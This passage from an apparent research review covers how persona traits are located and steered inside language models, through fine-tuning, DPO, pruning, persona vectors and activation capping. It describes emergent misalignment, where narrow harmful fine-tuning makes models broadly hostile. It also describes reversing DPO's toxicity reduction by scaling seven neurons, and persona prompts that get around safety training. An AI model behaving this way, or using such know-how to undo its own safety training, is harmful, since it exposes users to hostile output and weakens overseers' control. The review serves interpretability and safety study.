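A rise of 2.7 makes a token about 15 times as likely. So after this training, the model was more likely to produce the start of its animal's name even when asked about France, although the probability would usually still be tiny.

Kim and Choi tested the explanation on 29 contexts that were not in the training data. They measured how similar each context's activations were to the training key before fine-tuning. This similarity predicted the order of the later increases, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 in the two models.

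However, what they found is less selective than the word "memory" suggests. Between 91% and 99% of the name signal came from the part of the late neurons' activations that is the same at every position. The change therefore works mostly as a constant push towards one token, and the push is somewhat stronger or weaker depending on how closely the context resembles the training context.

### Why training puts it there

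Only a few tokens in the training examples depend on the animal. In "My favorite animal is the raven", everything before "raven" would be the same if the animal were a snail, so the trait-specific loss falls on the name. The quickest way to reduce that loss is to raise the logit of the name's first token.

A late layer can do this directly, because its output goes through little further processing. An early layer's output passes through many other layers first, so the most helpful change there points in a different direction. Kim and Choi measured how closely the gradient lined up with the direction of the name token. In Qwen, the similarity was 0.81 at layer 36, 0.32 at layer 28 and 0.04 at layer 20. The decline in Llama was almost the same.

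Restoring the output weights of the last six feedforward layers to their values from before training removed between 39% and 71% of the name signal, depending on the kind of list the model was writing. Restoring middle layers removed only 1% to 3%. The late output weights therefore matter far more than those in the middle, but a large part of the signal could survive outside them.

Attention still plays a part in the trained trait. Three of the late Qwen heads that help carry the trained name also carry the prompted one. Training hardly changed these heads' output weights, but their output differs because the changed feedforward layers have altered the residual stream they read. Prompted and trained traits also share some of the output neurons that help spell the name. The two therefore converge near the end of the network, although the prompted trait starts from text and the trained one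 from altered weights.

The trait's direction first appeared at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, whether the trait was prompted or trained. This layer therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases, and researchers who looked only for it would conclude that prompted and trained traits sit in the same place.

### How far a favourite animal goes

Kim and Choi's training recipe produces something much narrower than a persona. In the prompted model, "fish" was the strongest associate of "chub", but in the fine-tuned model it ranked 2,588th among the tokens that the trait promoted. Models trained to like, dislike or just mention an animal all promoted its name about equally, whether the context was about liking or disliking. They had learned which word to say after a certain kind of question, but little or no attitude towards the animal.

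Changing the training recipe also changed where the information went. When Kim and Choi trained liking and disliking on separate questions, the model did learn the difference. Restoring the late feedforward output weights then removed much of the name signal but hardly affected the attitude. Restoring the late input weights, which determine when neurons become active, removed 18% to 42% of the attitude and at most 13% of the name. So even for one animal in one model, the name and the attitude were in different places.

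A trait such as extraversion affects word choice throughout a reply, so its training loss would not be concentrated on one name, and there is less reason to expect late layers to store it. Late layers might still learn to promote exclamation marks and enthusiastic words, but deciding when an extravert would invite a stranger to dinner probably takes more than always promoting the same tokens.

### Preference training and toxicity

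Research on toxicity covers a broader change in behaviour and also finds trained changes in feedforward layers, but these are much less concentrated. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one text in a pair over the other. The neurons that promote swear words remained after this training but became less active.

The reason is a small shift in the residual stream that keeps it away from the patterns these neurons respond to. Lee and colleagues traced the shift to tiny changes in the output vectors of many earlier feedforward neurons. Most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to the shift. But most of the neurons are inactive on such prompts, and in GPT-2 an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. Multiplying by a negative activation reverses the direction of each change,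 so together the changes produce the shift.

Preference training had left the trait in the model and bypassed it, so the original behaviour was easy to restore. Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten, so that they responded to the shifted stream again. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about the same as before training.

Lower activation of toxic neurons explains only a small part of the improvement, so *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* also looked for what explains the rest. It sorted neurons into four groups by whether their output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether their activation is normally positive or negative. From each group, it took the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell during training, which together made up roughly half of all the neurons in the model. It then set these neurons in the untrained model to their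 activations from the trained model and left everything else unchanged.

| Model | Toxicity before | 256 most toxic neurons changed | All four groups changed | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

Changing the four groups of neurons reduced toxicity about as much as the training itself, and in two models more. The selection left out the neurons that training had pushed towards toxicity, which helps explain why it could do better. The result shows that small changes across feedforward neurons are enough to reduce toxicity, but not that training left attention unchanged. A neuron's activation after training depends on everything computed before it, including the output of any attention heads that has changed.

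Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO makes small changes throughout a model because it penalises the model for moving far from its original predictions. Kim and Choi's fine-tuning had no such penalty, which may be one reason its effect was concentrated in the last layers. The behaviours also differ, since avoiding toxic language involves many words and naming a favourite animal involves one.

In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) assume that training a persona mainly changes a sparse set of rows in a feedforward weight matrix, and they use this to derive how persona directions combine. The toxicity results make the assumption doubtful as a general rule.

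### Small adapters and broad misalignment

Of the trained traits in this literature, emergent misalignment is probably the closest to a persona. Researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, and it starts giving harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects too. They often fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains an adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to those weights.

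In 2025, Turner and colleagues showed that very small adapters are enough, including some that change only the output weights of a feedforward layer. The smallest kind has rank one, which means that it adds

$$\Delta W_2\, a = (c \cdot a)\, b$$

to the layer's output, where $a$ is again the vector of neuron activations. The adapter learns one pattern $c$ to respond to and one vector $b$ to write, so it amounts to a single key and a single value. That such a small addition can make a model broadly misaligned is good evidence that a feedforward layer can introduce a broad trait. But the researchers chose where to put the adapter. The result can't show where ordinary training, which is free to change every layer, would have put the trait.

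Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen 2.5 3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, using adapters on both attention and feedforward layers. They then looked for attention heads that moved the residual stream at layer 23 of 36 towards a direction for misaligned answers. Three of the five highest-ranked heads in each model were the same across all three models, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18.

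To test these heads, they replaced the outputs of each model's top five with those of the original model while it wrote its answers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, unmodified | Five selected heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed at least as coherent as before. Each figure for the unmodified model and the selected heads comes from 144 answers to only nine prompts, but the differences are large, especially for the financial and sports models.

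Attention therefore matters a great deal for a trained trait too, but this result doesn't show whether the trait is in those heads. The replacement outputs came from the original model run on the same text, so they undid both any change to the heads' own weights and any change in the input they received from earlier feedforward layers. Haseeb and Tahir searched only attention heads, so they could not have found a feedforward layer that mattered as much.

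In the opposite test, they put the five trained heads into the original model, and its residual stream at layer 23 moved only part of the way towards the misaligned direction. The shift was about 22% of the full difference between the original and trained models for the medical model, 48% for the financial one and 52% for the sports one. Other heads, feedforward layers or both must account for the rest.

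An informal experiment posted online in 2026 did include feedforward layers in its search. It used a Qwen 2.5 7B model that had been trained with an adapter to give bad medical advice, and divided the network into 784 attention heads and 224 slices of feedforward layers. The search copied the original model's activations into these components and kept those that made the answers safer without harming performance on science questions. It selected 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no feedforward slices. Repairing those heads raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36 medical questions, compared with 30 for the original model.

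According to the experimenter, the adapter changed only feedforward output weights. That is hard to reconcile with how the 17 heads were found, because the search began with the 200 components that the adapter had changed most. If the claim is right, the heads had the same weights in both models, and the repair worked by blocking a signal that feedforward layers had introduced lower down. This would be a clear case of training a trait into one kind of layer and removing it at another. The experiment used one training seed, so it suggests only that repair through attention is possible.

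### Personalities that were already in the weights

Pretraining on huge amounts of ordinary text also leaves a model able to imitate many characters. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to bring these out by deleting weights, without further training or a persona prompt. For each personality, they ran the model on a few hundred to a few thousand typical answers and scored each weight by multiplying its size by the average activation entering it. They kept the highest-scoring weights and set the rest, often 60% of the total, to zero.

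*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes steering with a persona vector as additive and using a subnetwork as multiplicative. It warns that the heavy pruning needed for a subnetwork may harm abilities that coarse benchmarks miss.

The personalities were Myers-Briggs types, which combine four either-or preferences, such as introverted or extraverted. Ye and colleagues compared which weights survived for opposite preferences in Llama 2 13B. The sets differed slightly more in feedforward layers than in attention layers (1.44% against 1.28% for introverts and extraverts, and 0.76% against 0.75% for intuition and sensing). Ye and colleagues conclude that personality depends primarily on feedforward layers, but the results don't justify "primarily" because the sets differed almost as much in attention layers.

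Their causal test looks stronger. Llama 3 8B answered a personality questionnaire as an ENFJ (extraverted, intuitive, feeling, judging) before pruning and as an INFP (introverted, intuitive, feeling, perceiving) after. The researchers then restored the deleted weights of one matrix at a time. They report that this changed little for most attention layers, and give three examples.

| Restored weights | Introverted–extraverted | Sensing–intuitive | Thinking–feeling | Perceiving–judging |
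|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12–2 | 4–16 | 3–17 | 15–4 |
| Attention, layer 0 | 11–3 | 5–15 | 3–17 | 17–2 |
| Feedforward input, layer 3 | 9–5 | 8–12 | 9–11 | 6–13 |
| Feedforward output, layer 25 | 10–4 | 5–15 | 4–16 | 9–10 |

Restoring either feedforward matrix moved the model from perceiving towards judging, as a return to its original personality would. But restoring the one in layer 3 also moved the model away from intuition and feeling. The original and pruned models share those preferences, so this second shift can't be a return to the original. Mixing one complete matrix with a heavily pruned network may simply disturb the answers.

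The comparison also favours feedforward layers because their matrices are larger. Each feedforward matrix in Llama 3 8B has 3.5 times as many weights as the attention matrix in the table, so restoring it puts back more of the original model. Restoring equal numbers of weights in each kind of layer would be a fairer test.

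## Does knowing where a trait is encoded tell you where to steer it?

Finding the layers that carry a trait may not show which layers to change, although it seems a sensible first step because prompted and trained traits can depend on different layers. Researchers who edit facts in language models assumed that locating a fact would show them which layer to edit, but its location turned out to be a poor guide.

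### The gap between locating and editing

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already predicted correctly. The study located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. This method adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "Space Needle", so that the model no longer outputs "Seattle". Restoring the original activations of a few neighbouring feedforward layers brings back some of the probability of "Seattle", and the layers that bring back the most supposedly hold the fact.

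The main editing method was ROME, which makes a small change to the output weights of one feedforward layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. Edits did not generally work better in layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

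ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little for other editing methods and goals, where success varied more. It never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation, and it explained the most when the edit closely imitated the tracing experiment.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, although only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what the model has built up in others. Tracing did help with choosing which token to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

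The gap may not carry over to traits, because ROME replaces one answer with another by changing weights, while steering usually changes activations throughout a reply. Where a trait appears to be encoded can also depend on the method used to find it. *Weight Patching* compared copying activations between models with copying weights, and the two methods identified systematically different components.

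### Truthfulness in random heads

Truthfulness is closer to a trait than a single fact is. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca 7B and selected the 16 that best separated truthful from untruthful answers. Steering these heads with the average difference between the two kinds of answer worked much better than steering 16 random heads the same way. Many researchers would take this as evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

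Wang and Veitch then replaced the average difference with the best edit that training could find for a given set of heads. With these edits, the random heads were often as good as the selected ones, and both did about as well as training across all the heads. They also tried 24 single heads chosen at random. Five matched the results of training across all the heads, and none of those five had a high probe score.

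A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model normally encodes the trait where the edit was made. Location still matters for simple steering, probably because an average difference contains only what a head already writes. Training, by contrast, can find any direction that later layers respond to. The evidence for the style modulation heads is stronger than steering alone would provide, because Izawa and colleagues also found that removing the heads weakened prompted personas.

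### Emotion: the best layer to read and the best layer to steer

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared probing and steering for emotion in three models that process text, sound and images. They trained probes at every layer and steered each layer in turn. Layer numbers below start at 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for a probe | Best layer for steering |
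|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 19 |

The best layer for probing and the best layer for steering were 7 to 10 layers apart. Using the probes to choose where to steer would have been especially bad in Qwen, where the best probe was in the last layer, so no later layer could respond to the change. The next table shows how much steering towards joy raised the probability that a separate classifier assigned to joy.

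| Layers steered in Qwen | Joy direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 18 | +0.15 | −0.07 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.55 | −0.10 |

The paper's headline 26-fold gap compares steering four layers with steering one. With one layer each, the gap is about sevenfold, and this ratio is also imprecise because the smaller effect could be zero. Probe accuracy was still somewhat informative, as its correlation with the steering effect across layers was between 0.36 and 0.55.

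The researchers describe the best depth for steering as stable across architectures, at between 48% and 74% of the way through the network. But that range covers a quarter of the layers, and the evidence from the third model, MiniCPM-o, is weak. When they steered four of its layers towards joy, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

Steering one layer can also fail because the effect doesn't last. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model at the layer where its probes were most accurate, and the change faded within a few layers. Steering a range of layers made the change persist to the output.

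In Qwen, steering worked best at about layer 19, while the name of the emotion usually became a likely next word only around layer 23. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found nearly the opposite for questions with one-word answers, such as which day of the week comes next. Billa applied the model's output word matrix at each layer and counted how often the right answer ranked first. In the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, the right answer never ranked first before layer 18, although a small trained network could recover 91% of the answers to sequence questions at layer 5. Steering did nothing in the middle layers and worked only in late layers where the output matrix could already recover the answer.

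The two results may differ because the researchers wanted to change different things. A late layer can promote "Thursday" directly, but a joyful reply needs different words at each step, so later layers have to turn the added direction into suitable words. Billa's refusal example fits this explanation, since a middle-layer vector worked there.

Location and steering match more closely in *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026). Venkatesh patched the residual stream between prompts such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" and a neutral version about receiving an email. The effect of good news peaked 53% to 66% of the way through three small models, and adding the good-news direction at those layers made responses to neutral prompts more positive. The planned test steered only the layer that patching had picked, so it can't show whether that layer works better than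 others.

Bad news peaked much earlier, at 14% to 27%, but this is hard to interpret because the published rule for finding the peak selects the layer where patching raises a positivity score the most. Bad news should lower that score, so unless Venkatesh reversed the sign for those prompts, the rule would select layers where patching did very little.

### Style vectors and persona vectors

To steer personas, researchers usually add a vector to the residual stream, which already contains the output of both attention and feedforward layers, so they don't have to choose between the two.

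In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) steered Alpaca 7B's output towards different sentiments, emotions and Shakespearean English. Each style vector is the average activation on sentences in one style minus the average on sentences in the other styles. Adding these vectors at layers 18 to 20 changed answers to open requests such as "Describe a piece of artwork", but had no notable effect on answers to factual questions.

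Probes separated positive from negative reviews almost perfectly at layers 18 to 20, but they already scored at least 0.97 out of 1 at layer 3. The probe results therefore ruled out very few layers. A small pilot study of steering also favoured layers 18 to 20, which is better evidence for choosing them.

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which apply the same idea to traits such as evil and sycophancy. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for the two ends of each Big Five trait. Another language model first turns a description of the trait into five pairs of opposite system prompts, 40 questions and a scoring guide. The researchers then use the answers to half of the questions to compute a residual-stream vector for each layer, much as in the style modulation study. They steer with these vectors and keep the layer that works best.

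This way of choosing a layer doesn't require knowing where the model encodes the trait. In Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 20 was best for eight of the ten vectors. Izawa and colleagues saw the trait direction turn at the same layer of that model and found their three heads there. For personas, this is the best example of a layer that is good for steering and is also where the trait was located, although the style modulation study found no such single layer in two other models.

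Even at a good layer, some traits were harder to change than others. At a strength of 2, the "nervous" vector raised its trait score from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100, while the "self-interested" vector raised its score only from 7.7 to 20.8. Feng and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to safety training.

On the personality test that Deng and colleagues designed, persona vectors scored 9.60 out of 10, compared with 9.43 for the edit of about 20,000 neurons and 8.20 for an earlier steering vector. The small difference between persona vectors and neuron editing means little, because the experiments may not have used the same judge and settings. But persona vectors and the earlier steering method both add a vector to one layer, so how researchers build the vector and choose the layer seems to matter a great deal.

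### Persona vectors early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted persona vectors from 17 saved versions of OLMo-3 7B, from early in pretraining to its end. Models at this stage don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Timing varied by trait. Evil reached its full effect early, while humour had barely appeared by the end.

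Vectors from early versions could also steer the finished chat model, which suggests that the model still used directions established in pretraining after later training. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of about 73 degrees. That similarity is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it shows that a vector can steer a trait without closely matching the direction that the same method later finds.

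The study can't show whether attention or feedforward layers form these directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered only layer 16 or 20, which they chose based on earlier findings, and a residual-stream vector combines the output of every layer below it.

### The Assistant Axis and activation capping

Constant steering changes every reply, including those that were already fine. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a method that acts only when a model moves too far from its usual assistant character. They had three models play 275 roles, such as bard, ghost and consultant, and answer 240 questions in each. They then subtracted the average activation across roles from the average for the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

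During conversations about coding, the models stayed near the assistant end of this axis. They drifted away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. To limit the drift, the researchers applied activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, taken to have length one, and $\tau$ is the lowest allowed position on it. The invented example below uses $\tau = 5$.

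| Position on the axis before | Amount added | Position after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| −1 | 6 | 5 |

They set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-play data, which was close to the average for ordinary assistant replies. They then tested ranges of layers at different depths. The best were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Capping a single layer had no useful effect.

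With these settings, harmful replies to prompts that used a persona to get around safety training fell by nearly 60%. Scores for instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not drop overall. The researchers used the same evaluations to choose the settings, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts, although they also checked the method in separate conversations.

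Lu and colleagues mapped the personas mostly with activations from the middle layer, but capping worked best in deeper layers, which they too found by trying different ones. Capping also doesn't depend on whether an unwanted character came from the prompt or developed during the conversation, as long as the character lowers the model's position on the axis.

### Why a stored vector can't replace the prompt

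If some layer stored a persona, copying its activation into a prompt without the persona text should reproduce the character. Xu tested this with prompts such as "As Yoda, write a haiku about Monday mornings". Comparing prompts with and without the persona and the task gave one vector for each, $\Delta_X$ for the persona and $\Delta_Y$ for the task. Xu then replaced the last-position activation in the full prompt with

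$$h_{\text{baseline}} + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y$$

In Gemma 2 2B, the replacement hardly changed the predictions over the next ten tokens when it was made in an early layer. The median divergence between predictions with and without the replacement was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10 and 0.371 at layer 14. This suggests that the persona and task combine almost by simple addition near the start of the answer. The layer 6 result is weaker evidence for this than its small divergence implies, because the persona text was still in the prompt and attention in later layers could have corrected errors made at layer 6.

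Without the persona text, even the exact activation from the persona run closed little of the 3.05 gap for the longer personas. The stored vector did worse, leaving a median divergence of 2.84 at layer 14. Inserting stored vectors in three layers gave 2.81, and inserting them in seven gave 3.04, almost no improvement.

While a model writes, it keeps the keys and values that each attention layer computed for earlier tokens, and later tokens can attend to them. The persona text therefore keeps influencing the reply from its own positions, across many layers. Layer 14 at the last position holds only some of this information, so it would be misleading to call it the store of a prompted persona. The saved keys and values fit that term better than any one layer does. Early feedforward layers may have helped compute those keys and values, and the model's weights contain what it has learned about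 engineers or chefs in general.

Persona vectors work without a persona text because researchers add them at every step of the reply. Xu's replacement acted only at the last position of the prompt, so its timing contributed to its failure, as well as its location.

Choosing when to steer can also go wrong. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, steered four models towards different problem-solving characters, such as a planner or a verifier, in different paragraphs of their reasoning. Accuracy rose slightly in three models, by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points, but fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in the fourth. They had used activations that predicted correct answers to choose the characters and paragraphs. Random directions generally predicted correctness about as well, so the persona vectors may not have identified what would help the models answer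 correctly.

### Removing hidden assumptions about the user

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) used patching to choose where to intervene. They studied how models change their film recommendations when a conversation hints at the user's race, gender or age. The study concerns how the model represents the user rather than its own persona, but the method would be much the same for a trait.

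They ran matched conversations with and without the hints, then copied the last-position residual stream from the first into the second, just after each attention layer. Each layer received the score

$$S_\ell = 1 - \frac{D(p_{\text{patched}},\, p_{\text{hint}})}{D(p_{\text{neutral}},\, p_{\text{hint}})}$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two sets of next-token probabilities. A score of 1 means that the patch fully reproduced the effect of the hints. Although the patch comes right after attention, it copies everything that earlier feedforward layers wrote too, so it can't credit attention with the effect.

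The score is also biased toward late layers. The last position's residual stream in the final block determines the next token by itself, so patching it gives a score of almost exactly 1 regardless of what the model does with the hints.

At the top-ranked layers, Yan and colleagues averaged the difference between the two conversations to get a direction $v$, then changed the residual stream while the model wrote:

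$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v\cdot h)\,v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the part of $h$ along $v$. The experiments went up to $\alpha = 5$, which turns a component of 2 into −8 and so pushes the model hard in the opposite direction instead of just removing the signal.

In Qwen3 8B at $\alpha = 5$, removing the race direction lowered the share of recommended films tagged as Black, Asian or white by 0.128 when the conversation hinted at both race and age. Each list had five films, so this is about two fewer tagged films in every three lists. The share counts all three tags together, whichever race the conversation hinted at. Removing a random direction changed it by only 0.001. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 2.8 percentage points at full strength and stayed within 0.6 points of normal at $\alpha = 1$.

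Removing one assumption without affecting another was harder. With the strength chosen to reduce the targeted content most, that content fell significantly in seven of 18 combinations of model and attribute. The other attribute stayed unchanged in only three of those seven. In the clearest success, the gender direction in Mistral 7B lowered gender-associated recommendations by 0.169 and changed race-associated ones by 0.004.

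The method often moved recommendations further than a prompt telling the model to ignore demographics, and in Mistral that prompt sometimes had the wrong effect. But comparisons with random directions and prompts test the choice of direction, not the choice of layer. Applying the same method to layers with low patching scores would show whether locating the signal had helped.

### Choosing where to intervene

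Which part of the model to target depends on how the trait got into the model and on whether the aim is to understand the trait or control it. In each case, comparing that part with others can show that it isn't special.

| Place | When to consider it | What would expose a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward output at the persona token | A single word in the prompt sets the trait, and the aim is to study its path | Swapping words that assign no persona has the same effect |
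| A few middle-layer heads | Steering the whole stream damages the text | Random heads work as well, or the prompted trait survives when the chosen heads are zeroed |
| Many neurons | The trait affects long replies, and editing every layer is practical | Equally active random neurons from the same layers work as well, or the effect disappears on new topics |
| Residual stream | The aim is control, and the source of the trait is unknown | A random direction of the same length, or the same method at other layers, works as well |

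The persona token is the least useful place for general control, because a trained trait may have no such token and a long persona description has many. But the token is a good place to test whether early feedforward layers do anything specific to personas.

The easiest way to start controlling a trait is to steer the residual stream, testing several layers and ranges of layers. If the text becomes incoherent before the trait is strong enough, the style modulation heads are worth trying, since they usually did best in the five-site comparison in Qwen and Llama. Editing thousands of neurons also worked well, but it requires far more measurement than steering with a single vector.

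These methods should also have to beat a good prompt. In Llama, where the emotion circuits worked best, they barely outperformed asking for the emotion. Comparisons should use settings that leave the text equally coherent, because stronger steering can make almost any location look effective. Researchers should also choose the layer using one set of questions and measure its effect on another, since the best of 30 layers will look better than it is on the questions used to choose it.
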